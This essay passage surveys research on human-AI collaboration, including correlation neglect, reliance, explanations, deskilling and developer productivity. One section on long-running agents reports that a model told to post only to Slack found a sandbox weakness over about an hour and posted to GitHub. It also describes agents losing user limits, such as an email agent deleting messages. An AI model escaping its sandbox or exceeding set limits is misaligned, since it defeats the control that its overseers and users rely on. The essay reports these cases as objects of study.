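People who use both sources can still combine them wrongly. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. Amin and colleagues calculate that a single flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. Two flags raise it to 83.1% if they rest on separate evidence, such as a bedside examination and a laboratory record.

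If both flags respond to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second adds no information, so the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks this will still arrive at 83.1%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect, in which people treat two sources as independent when they share evidence, and so count that evidence twice.

Amin and colleagues work out when this mistake outweighs the benefit of advice. They measure the quality of evidence by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Let $\tau_0$ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, $\tau_H$ that of the person's evidence and $\tau_A$ that of the AI's. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If $T$ is the sum of the three precisions, someone who neglects the overlap has an expected squared error of

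$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T}\right).$$

The factor $1/T$ is the error that would remain if the two sources really were separate, and the fraction inside the brackets is the proportion by which overlap increases it. With $\tau_0 = \tau_H = 1$ and an overlap of 70%, their formulas give these errors:

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI, counting twice | Ideal use of both |
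|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

The weakest AI in the table makes the person perform slightly worse, even though it provides some new information. The middle one helps. With the strongest, the person does better than they would without it but worse than the AI would alone. An ideal decision-maker would still benefit from the person's evidence in that last row, so the double counting is the only reason to remove the person.

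When the overlap is below one half, any informative AI helps even a person who makes this mistake. Above one half, the AI helps such a person only if its precision exceeds $(\tau_0 + \tau_H)(2\lambda - 1)$, which is 0.8 in this example. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap depends mainly on the field of work and stays roughly constant as models improve, because a better model draws more cues from the same pool. A new sensor, or a change in what people pay attention to, would change the overlap. A model can therefore score higher when tested alone by getting better at what its users already know, without becoming much more useful to them.

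Professional radiologists do seem to neglect correlation. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked them to assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without contextual information the AI lacked. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which appears to reuse the same data, describes that information as the patient's clinical history. In the design it analyses, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of the four combinations.

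The clinical history improved the radiologists' performance on average, but the AI predictions did not, partly because the radiologists treated the predictions as independent of their own information. They also gave the predictions too little weight, a mistake that the model of Amin and colleagues leaves out. The two mistakes may partly offset each other, since a radiologist who underweights a prediction also underweights the evidence they would otherwise count twice. But they also underweight any new information in the prediction.

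Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Sorting the cases is difficult, because a rule that gives the AI every case on which it is confident would also give it the slope with the crack. Dividing the work this way is safer where private facts rarely change the answer, or where someone can easily report them before the cases are sorted.

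### When working together guarantees a gain

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which only about 30% of cases achieved it. On average, the team did worse than its better member by 0.23 standard deviations. According to a review by Tong (2026), *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, teams tend to fall short when making judgments and decisions but tend to show gains when creating content.

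Success is even rarer under the stricter benchmark in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026), which compares the pair with an imaginary judge who always picks the better of the two answers. A person who only chooses between their own answer and the AI's can never beat this judge. Ferrario suggests that the benchmark may suit high-stakes uses. It shows how much people could gain by choosing better, but a county deciding whether to employ inspectors only needs to know whether they improve on the rating alone by enough to cover their wages.

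Even a perfectly rational person may be unable to ensure that using an AI improves their judgments if they do not know how good the AI is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies someone who knows how accurate their own judgment is and how the AI's answers relate to it, but not how closely those answers track the truth. A scientist is often in this position, since running 1,000 experiments costs far more than asking a language model to predict the results. The question is whether the scientist can find a rule for using the AI that does better than ignoring it at every level of AI quality they consider possible.

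They can if the AI's answers have at least some minimum positive association with the truth and its errors do not tend to go in the same direction as theirs. The scientist can tolerate some shared error, but only up to a limit. For predictions scored by squared error, a guaranteed gain exists exactly when

$$\gamma < \delta\, \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the truth, $\phi_H$ is the person's judgment, $\delta$ is the smallest covariance between the AI's answer and the truth that the person considers possible, and $\gamma$ is the largest possible covariance between the person's error and the AI's. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's judgment that comes from error.

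If that share is 25% and $\delta$ is 0.4, then $\gamma$ must be below 0.1. For an expert with a share of 10%, the limit drops to 0.04. The better the person already is, the more the AI's mistakes have to differ from theirs. The guaranteed gain also shrinks quickly as $\gamma$ approaches the limit. Other things equal, a $\gamma$ at half the limit removes three quarters of the gain.

If the person knew the AI's true quality, any new information in its answers would be enough. Uncertainty about the AI alone makes the stricter condition necessary, and Byun and Wilder expect that other uncertainty, such as about the person's own accuracy, would make a guarantee harder to obtain.

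They then measured shared error with GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025, and its smaller version. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.216 for predictions about 43 social science survey experiments and 0.963 for a set of general forecasting questions. The second figure needs caution because the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.514. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25 or lower on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so something about those forecasts or their scoring is unusual.

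Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer lowered the correlation for the survey experiments to −0.338. This was the only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task in which the correlation turned negative. With that prompt, the best combined prediction had about 6% less squared error than the best prediction from the human forecasts alone. Byun and Wilder conclude that developers would have to train models to supply what people lack, and Amin and colleagues recommend the same.

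Working with an AI can also lead people to contribute less of what they know and the AI does not. *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?* (Andreas Fügener and colleagues, 2021) found that AI advice made people individually more accurate, but their answers became more alike and reflected less of this unique knowledge. A manager who tracks each person's accuracy would see an improvement, even though the errors of the staff and the AI may be growing more similar, which makes the condition for a guaranteed gain less likely to hold.

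### Instructions lost in long runs

An agent that works for hours or days can lose facts that the user supplied at the start. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that the company's models "were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is one run of a model on a task). Training a model specifically to remember instructions kept its behaviour in line with what users wanted for longer. The company gives no figures for either finding.

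It also does not report what users believed while this was happening. But a user who has set a limit has little reason to think it has lapsed, since an agent that has lost the limit does not pause or ask for it again. Summer Yue was in this position when her email agent began deleting messages. As with the crack in the slope, the input lacked the deciding fact, and the agent was no more hesitant without it.

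Short trials are a poor guide to the risk that an agent will lose an instruction. An agent with a 2% chance of losing an instruction in each hour of work would still have it 96% of the time after two hours, so a user who tries the agent on small tasks will probably see it obey. After 50 hours, it would have the instruction only 36% of the time. OpenAI found that its evaluations had missed unwanted behaviour in a model built for long runs, and paused internal access until it had written new evaluations and added monitoring of whole runs.

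An agent can also break a limit for other reasons, such as a conflicting instruction. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a model working on a public benchmark was told to post its results only to Slack, the workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox (the restricted environment meant to block outside access) and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI describes the model as following the benchmark's instructions, and does not say that it had forgotten the instruction to use only Slack.

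Repeating a limit every few hours would help an agent that forgets it, but may do little for one that remembers it and gives priority to a competing instruction. Blocking the forbidden action from outside the model does not depend on the model's memory, but in this case the block lasted only an hour.

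## When people cannot tell which AI outputs are wrong

People who check AI outputs often cannot tell which ones are wrong. They may know that a system is wrong one time in ten but have no reason to overrule a particular output, as an inspector has for overruling a slope's rating after seeing a crack in it.

### A model of reliance

Suppose reviewers at a bank label suspicious payments as fraudulent or genuine. An AI system suggests a label for each, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. Because there are only two labels, rejecting a wrong suggestion always gives the right label, and rejecting a right suggestion always gives the wrong one. Let $p$ be the AI's accuracy, $a$ the share of its right suggestions that reviewers accept, and $r$ the share of its wrong suggestions that they reject. The joint accuracy is then

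$$p\,a + (1-p)\,r.$$

With $p = 90\%$, $a = 98\%$ and $r = 20\%$, this comes to 90.2%. The reviewers add almost nothing, since accepting every suggestion would give 90%. The bank still has good reason to be pleased if the reviewers' unaided baseline (their accuracy without the AI) is 80%.

Now fraudsters change their methods and the AI gets worse, while the reviewers keep their habits.

| AI accuracy | Joint accuracy | Unaided baseline | Suggestions accepted |
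|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.2% | 80% | 96.2% |
| 80% | 82.4% | 80% | 94.4% |
| 70% | 74.6% | 80% | 92.6% |

Once the AI's accuracy drops below about 77%, the bank would do better to switch it off. But the bank may not know the joint accuracy, because it may learn of a missed fraud only when a customer complains weeks later. The acceptance rate is much easier to track, since software can count it without knowing the right labels, but it barely changes as the AI's accuracy falls.

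The acceptance rate is $pa + (1-p)(1-r)$. Each percentage point of accuracy that the AI loses lowers joint accuracy by $a - r = 0.78$ points but lowers the acceptance rate by only $a + r - 1 = 0.18$ points. If reviewers accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, the acceptance rate would not change. The rate is therefore least sensitive to the AI's decline when reviewers cannot tell right from wrong, which is when the bank most needs a warning.

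A manager who counted rejections instead would see them nearly double, from 3.8% to 7.4%, but would not know why. If the AI stayed at 90% accuracy but reviewers accepted 94% of its right suggestions instead of 98%, rejections would also rise to 7.4%. Joint accuracy would then be 86.6%, and switching off the AI would be a mistake.

Reviewers who somehow learned that the AI's accuracy had fallen to 70% could return to 80% accuracy by ignoring the AI. But knowing its average accuracy would only help them decide whether to use it, not which suggestions to reject.

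The 20% is the most questionable number in the example. Reviewers who ignored the AI would reject 80% of its wrong suggestions, if those payments were no harder to judge than the rest. The example therefore assumes that seeing a wrong suggestion lowers their accuracy from 80% to 20%.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

An experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025, gives some idea of how much harm a wrong suggestion does. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses (Ohio State News, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, 2025). They reviewed ten past intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and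 low ratings to the others.

Every case came with a chart of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The researchers varied what the AI added to the chart: nothing, a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care, annotations that highlighted relevant data, or both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. These percentages are relative to how well people told emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. If unaided participants rated their concern 3 points higher on average for emergencies than for non-emergencies, a 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points and a 100% deterioration would close it. A 120% deterioration would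 reverse the gap, so participants would be more concerned about the non-emergency patients.

The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants without AI found easy. Its misleading predictions led people to misjudge these cases instead of correcting its errors. Follow-up analyses suggested that people did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong. The researchers think the predictions changed how people assessed the patients, and do not attribute the mistakes to laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the work to the AI. An early proposal seems to have influenced the flight planners who saw a poor route in much the same way.

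The invented 20% is lower than these results imply when they are roughly converted to the bank's terms. An unaided accuracy of 80% is 30 points better than guessing. Increasing that margin by 60% gives $a = 98\%$, as in the example, but reducing it by 110% gives $r = 47\%$. With that figure, the bank would do better without the AI only if the AI's accuracy fell below about 65%, rather than 77%. The conversion treats ratings of concern as decisions to accept or reject, so it gives only a sense of scale.

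The experiment also leaves out options that nurses have on a ward, such as checking on the patient or asking a colleague when in doubt. Giving a high rating is also different from calling for help. The figures for the most misleading predictions show how bad the results can get, but not how often a hospital would see such results. Although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience, 12 licensed nurses are too few to establish how experienced staff would behave.

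### Joint activity testing

Morey, Rayo and Woods designed the experiment as an example of joint activity testing, a method they have been developing since 2020. People do the task with the AI on increasingly challenging cases, chosen so that the AI does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. The testers report how people performed at each level of AI performance instead of averaging the results.

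An average improvement can hide cases in which an AI system makes people's judgment worse. Suppose that 90% of a system's predictions improve a nurse's judgment by 60% and the other 10% worsen it by 110%. The average is a 43% improvement, which would persuade most hospitals to buy the system. They could not tell from that average that the nurse's judgment had become slightly worse than guesswork for one patient in ten.

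Separate results also let an organisation estimate what would happen if the AI got worse. A bank that has measured $a$ and $r$ can calculate the joint accuracy for any $p$, which it can't do from a single score of 90.2%. The estimate assumes that people's habits would stay the same. A test full of bad advice may also make people warier than they are at work, so to measure their usual behaviour, an employer would have to slip cases with known answers into their ordinary work.

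The researchers acknowledge that their method requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone. Ohio State News reports that most of their lab's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. The researchers also warn against simply patching each failure a test reveals, because no test can cover every situation and a patch can introduce new failures. They would rather use the results to help people recognise and recover from errors that nobody predicted. They have a stake in the method and are building software to make it easier to use, but anyone can check the arithmetic behind their argument against averaging.

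### The lumberjack claim

The nursing AI only gave advice. Many systems also carry out the decision, which leaves people with less to do and perhaps less chance of noticing an error. In the NASA talk *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) used a tree to summarise the claim that this makes failures worse: the taller the tree, the harder it falls.

The height of the tree stands for the degree of automation, which is how much of the work the machine takes over and how close it comes to making the decision. For example, a collision-avoidance aid for aircraft could show the pilot all nearby traffic, pick out the most threatening aircraft, suggest a climb or a turn, or order a climb. According to the lumberjack claim, a higher degree of automation helps more when the automation is right and hurts more when it is wrong. The harm should be greatest the first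 time the automation fails, because nobody expects the failure. Wickens explains that people who no longer do a task look at it less and understand less of what the automation is doing. Over time, they also lose the skill to take over.

He and his colleagues tested the claim with a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts operate. Participants used three camera views to guide the arm past hazards to a target. They steered by hand, followed an orange line that showed the correct path, or supervised an autopilot that followed the line. They practised for several hours and completed six trials in which everything worked. The researchers then entered the wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. The warning that should have sounded near a hazard also failed.

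While the automation worked, participants did better with the orange line than by hand, and better still with the autopilot. When the automation failed, those using the autopilot did worst at keeping the arm away from the table and out of the forbidden zones, while those using the line did little worse than those working by hand. A meta-analysis by Wickens, Linda Onnasch and others found the same general pattern across earlier studies. People were also less aware of the situation at higher degrees of automation, but Wickens describes this effect as weak and notes that the correlation does not prove that reduced awareness caused the worse performance when automation failed.

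The evidence against the claim comes from more realistic settings. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) gave expert operators realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. They did not find the trade-off. Elsewhere, they draw on twenty years of such studies to argue against designing systems around "models of questionable predictive value".

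In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that features of the simulation, the measures and the results limited what the experiment could show. As their title indicates, they accept that the degree of automation (DOA) made no difference in that experiment, so the dispute is over whether it should have been expected to.

*Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) also studied a complex control task. It found that more automation reduced people's perceived workload in both normal and disrupted conditions, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. This is weaker evidence against the lumberjack claim than it may seem, because the claim concerns what happens when the automation itself is wrong, and automation can keep working correctly during a disruption.

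The results may conflict because people had different amounts of independent evidence for checking the automation. In the robotic-arm experiment, the hazard warning failed at the same moment as the guidance, so participants had little except the camera views to alert them. A real control room has many separate instruments and usually several people looking at them. If this is the reason, a high degree of automation is dangerous mainly where people have no other way to see that it is wrong. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference, so for now it makes sense to test each system for the lumberjack effect rather than assume it will occur.

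### Do explanations solve the problem?

Many people would reply that an AI should explain its outputs, so that its users can spot the errors. In the reliance model, an explanation changes joint accuracy by

$$p\,\Delta a + (1-p)\,\Delta r,$$

where $\Delta a$ and $\Delta r$ are the changes in how often people accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. If an explanation makes every suggestion more convincing, $a$ rises but $r$ falls. Invented figures for the bank show how much this matters.

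| What reviewers see | $a$ | $r$ | Joint accuracy, AI at 90% | Joint accuracy, AI at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 98% | 20% | 90.2% | 74.6% |
| Explanation that makes every suggestion more convincing | 99% | 10% | 90.1% | 72.3% |
| Evidence that exposes wrong suggestions | 96% | 60% | 92.4% | 85.2% |

A trial of the convincing explanation while the AI was still 90% accurate would show almost no difference, and reviewers might well prefer it. The harm would appear only once the AI became less accurate. Evidence that exposes errors makes reviewers reject a few more correct suggestions, but the bank still does better than it would without the AI, even when the AI is 70% accurate.

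The annotations in the nursing experiment did not expose errors in this way. Adding them to the predictions made no significant difference, even when the data they highlighted did not support the prediction. Annotations shown alone affected people's judgments in a similar way to the predictions, but less strongly. Rayo thinks the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen, so the same annotations might work better beside a less prominent prediction. A standard explanation also added nothing in the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues.

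Wickens reports a more encouraging result from an air traffic control experiment that Fitri Trapsilawati ran for her doctorate. The 48 participants, who all had some experience of the work, used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. Their radar showed the traffic from above, and from the radar alone they could not see at a glance which aircraft were climbing or descending into each other's path. Half of the participants also had a side view that showed altitudes. After several rounds of perfect advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have sent an aircraft into conflict with a third aircraft. Participants who had only the radar resolved far fewer conflicts at that point, while the performance of those with the side view fell much less. The side view also slightly improved routine performance.

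Wickens calls this transparency, a term he uses for both explanations of what automation is doing and clear displays of the data behind it. That difference may explain why the two experiments had different results. The nurses' annotations pointed to data already on the chart, while the side view showed the controllers where the other aircraft were, which they needed to know to see that the advice was bad. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments involved different tasks and different people. It does fit Morey, Rayo and Woods's proposed design principle that a machine should make its mismatches with the world visible to people even when it cannot detect them itself.

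### Developers who thought they were faster

People who can spot errors still have to spend time doing so, and they may not notice how much. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in which METR's 16 developers took longer with AI but believed that they had been faster. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Before learning which of their 246 tasks would allow AI, the developers forecast how long each would take with and without it. The researchers measured

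$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}} - 1,$$

with an adjustment for how difficult the developers had expected each task to be. The developers had forecast $S = -24\%$, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted about $-39\%$ and $-38\%$. The result was $+19\%$.

Unlike the nurses, the developers rejected much of the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code. The finished work was of similar quality with and without AI, but it took longer with AI. Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking things up, and more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. Reviewing and cleaning up that output took about 9% of their time.

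The study does not fully explain why the developers did not notice the slowdown, Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told Davison in *Does AI really make coding faster?*. One likely reason is that developers do each task only once, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. The researchers calculated the slowdown from times the developers had reported. Each developer had the times for about 15 tasks, but the slowdown became clear only when all the tasks were compared. Some developers also said that AI made the work less effortful, and easier work may feel faster.

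The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how the AI would affect the time taken. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they used AI.

This misjudgment is better established than the slowdown. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect may have been close to zero. But even with a 2% slowdown, developers who believed AI had cut their time by 20% would have been wrong by 22 percentage points.

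The slowdown may not apply to other kinds of programming. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts it with a trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which freelancers finished a standard task, writing a basic web server, 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that this task is unlike most software work and probably similar to much of the AI's training data.

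METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to reduce completion time by 18% for the original developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include no effect. Refusals to take part biased the results, and so did the developers' choice of tasks. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. Others used several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

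Because of the follow-up, METR now thinks current tools probably do speed developers up, but it has no reliable figure for how much. The follow-up also showed that an unaided baseline is hard to get, because the developers who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it. This problem will grow as people rely more on AI.

Surveys avoid this problem, but they depend on the judgments that the original trial called into question. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have considered not worth doing. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value, perhaps because they knew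 about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

The claims have since grown. In November 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025. Productivity and model improvement are different measures, so the staff could be right about their own work even though the company's rate of progress had only doubled. But METR treated their answers as very weak evidence, partly because they came from informal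 polls answered with little effort, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

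## How one party's extra effort hides the other's decline

People who can recognise an AI system's errors often fix them before anyone else sees the result. For example, when a translation program gets worse, an editor might spend an extra hour correcting its drafts, and that hour is the only sign of the decline.

### Repairs that keep up until time runs out

Let $e$ be the share of passages that the program gets wrong, and $f$ the share of those errors that editors repair. The delivered error rate, which is what remains after people have checked and repaired the output, is

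$$e(1-f).$$

Suppose the program gets 5% of passages wrong and the editors repair 80% of the errors, so readers find mistakes in 1.0% of passages. Then an update triples the program's error rate to 15%. The editors run into mistakes more often, read more carefully and repair 93% of them. Readers now find mistakes in 1.05% of passages, a difference they wouldn't notice, but the editors make about 140 repairs per 1,000 passages instead of 40.

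They can keep this up only while they have time. The table assumes that they can make at most 150 repairs per 1,000 passages.

| Program's error rate | Repairs per 1,000 passages | Delivered error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 1.0% |
| 15% | 140 | 1.05% |
| 16% | 150 | 1.0% |
| 18% | 150 | 3.0% |
| 20% | 150 | 5.0% |

The program's error rate can more than triple without affecting readers. Above 16%, the editors have no time left, so every further error gets through. The error rate readers see then rises fivefold while the program's own rate rises by only a quarter. The result can change abruptly even if the fault worsens no faster than before, as happens when an autopilot reaches its limit.

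A staff shortage can have the same effect. If a third of the editors fell ill while the program's error rate was 5%, the rest could still make 100 repairs and would need to make only 40. If the program's error rate were 15%, the same shortage would raise the delivered error rate from about 1% to 5%.

This kind of masking requires people who are good at spotting errors. The bank's reviewers caught only one wrong suggestion in five, so they could not have hidden much of a decline.

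The model also assumes that overworked editors keep checking everything and simply run out of time for repairs. In practice they may check less. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), a study of generative AI at hackathons (short programming competitions), found that under time pressure, participants who preferred to review AI output in small pieces began accepting larger contributions with less scrutiny. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows how much can depend on checking, in an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer. All 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure corrected it, and all 16 errors that escaped came from reviews that never looked at such a line. The experiment used only one AI model, so the exact split may not carry over to people.

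### Success rates that include human help

Published success rates for AI agents can include many tasks in which people intervened. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between January and July, the company's agents generally became more successful at tasks its own researchers gave them. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes.

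Suppose agents complete 60 out of 100 such tasks, 27 without help and 33 with people stepping in. Without any interventions, they might have completed anywhere from 27 to 60, since some of the help may have been unnecessary. If the success rate later rises to 70%, the agents may have improved, or the researchers may have got better at noticing when an agent needs help. Readers can't tell which from the success rate alone, so it helps that OpenAI published the interventions too.

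People also have limited time to intervene. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If that ratio keeps rising, each hour of an agent's work will get less human attention, which is safe only if the agents need less help.

Code review shows what happens when output grows faster than the time people have to check it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague traditionally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Shyam Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. AI came to write about 90% of the pull requests, and the company approached its target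 in the tenth month.

The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. None of this affected the number of merged pull requests, which the company used to measure success.

It is unclear whether the code got worse. Engineers did not undo or fix merged changes more often than before, which suggests the automated reviewers may have been doing the job well. But engineers can only fix faults they have noticed. Reviewing code is also how engineers learn what their colleagues have built, and losing that knowledge might not cause trouble until something breaks.

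The company was unusually keen on AI, so it may not be typical, but there are signs of strain elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per thousand lines, whether or not the code showed signs of AI authorship. AI-written pull requests were also less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but this gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

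Surveys suggest that much of the extra work goes into reviewing. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 respondents reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026), developers reported on average that AI had cut their time on every development task surveyed except reviewing. Some described a growing burden of checking, while others said they had become less cautious. In the repair model, the first group is working harder to keep $f$ high, and the second is letting it fall.

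Many organisations could not tell which is happening, because they do not know $e$ either. Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering staff, 62% of whom frequently rely on AI agents to work out why a system has failed. More than half had no way to measure whether the agents were right. Splunk, which ran the survey, sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in that finding.

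Some companies have stopped human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's instruction to its agents that humans must not review code. Defenders of this practice see human review as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains. Automated reviewers can handle more code, which raises the limit in the repair model. But if the reviewing AI tends to make the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the code, the extra capacity will not help with those mistakes.

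### AI that makes up for fading skill

AI can also hide a decline in people. Suppose a doctor looking for growths in the bowel spots a share $h$ of them, and an AI system points out a share $m$ of those the doctor misses. Together they find

$$1-(1-h)(1-m).$$

With $h = 70\%$ and $m = 90\%$, the doctor and the AI together find 97% of growths. If the doctor comes to rely on the AI and now spots only 50%, together they still find 95%. The hospital sees a drop of two points, although the doctor's unaided detection rate has fallen by 20. The loss becomes visible when the AI is off or fails to recognise a type of growth.

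Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a Polish study of 19 doctors at four centres. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are examinations of the large bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen.

The centres were in a randomised trial that switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI arrived. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it.

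The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations before the introduction of AI to 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%.

A hospital that compared only the days with and without AI would credit the AI with a gain of 2.9 points. Yet the rate with AI was 3.1 points lower than before the hospital had any AI, although that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because their comparison groups may include doctors who already perform worse unaided because they have used AI.

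The low rate with AI is also a problem for this explanation. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI adds about 8 percentage points to detection, so the rate should have been around 36% if nothing else had changed. The doctors may have lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without AI.

The patients seen before and after the centres introduced AI may well have been different. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients were somewhat younger, which tends to lower detection, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not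 remove the decline. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not rule out that busier doctors were hurrying.

The decline was also uneven. Detection fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean (unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones). The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not fall, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a decline.

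Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change over a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if three months of using AI had eroded them. A change in attention is more plausible, because doctors who are used to having growths marked for them may search less actively when the marks are missing. The researchers cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using such a system. If attention did change, the effect may be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

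In a letter to the journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the study's findings more favourably. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and may put the effort into something else, such as making sure they have seen the whole lining of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. In a published reply, the researchers who ran the study described it as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

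However, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal for AI-assisted colonoscopy. It is therefore still uncertain whether AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy. The Polish results are a good reason to measure deskilling, but they do not establish that it occurred.

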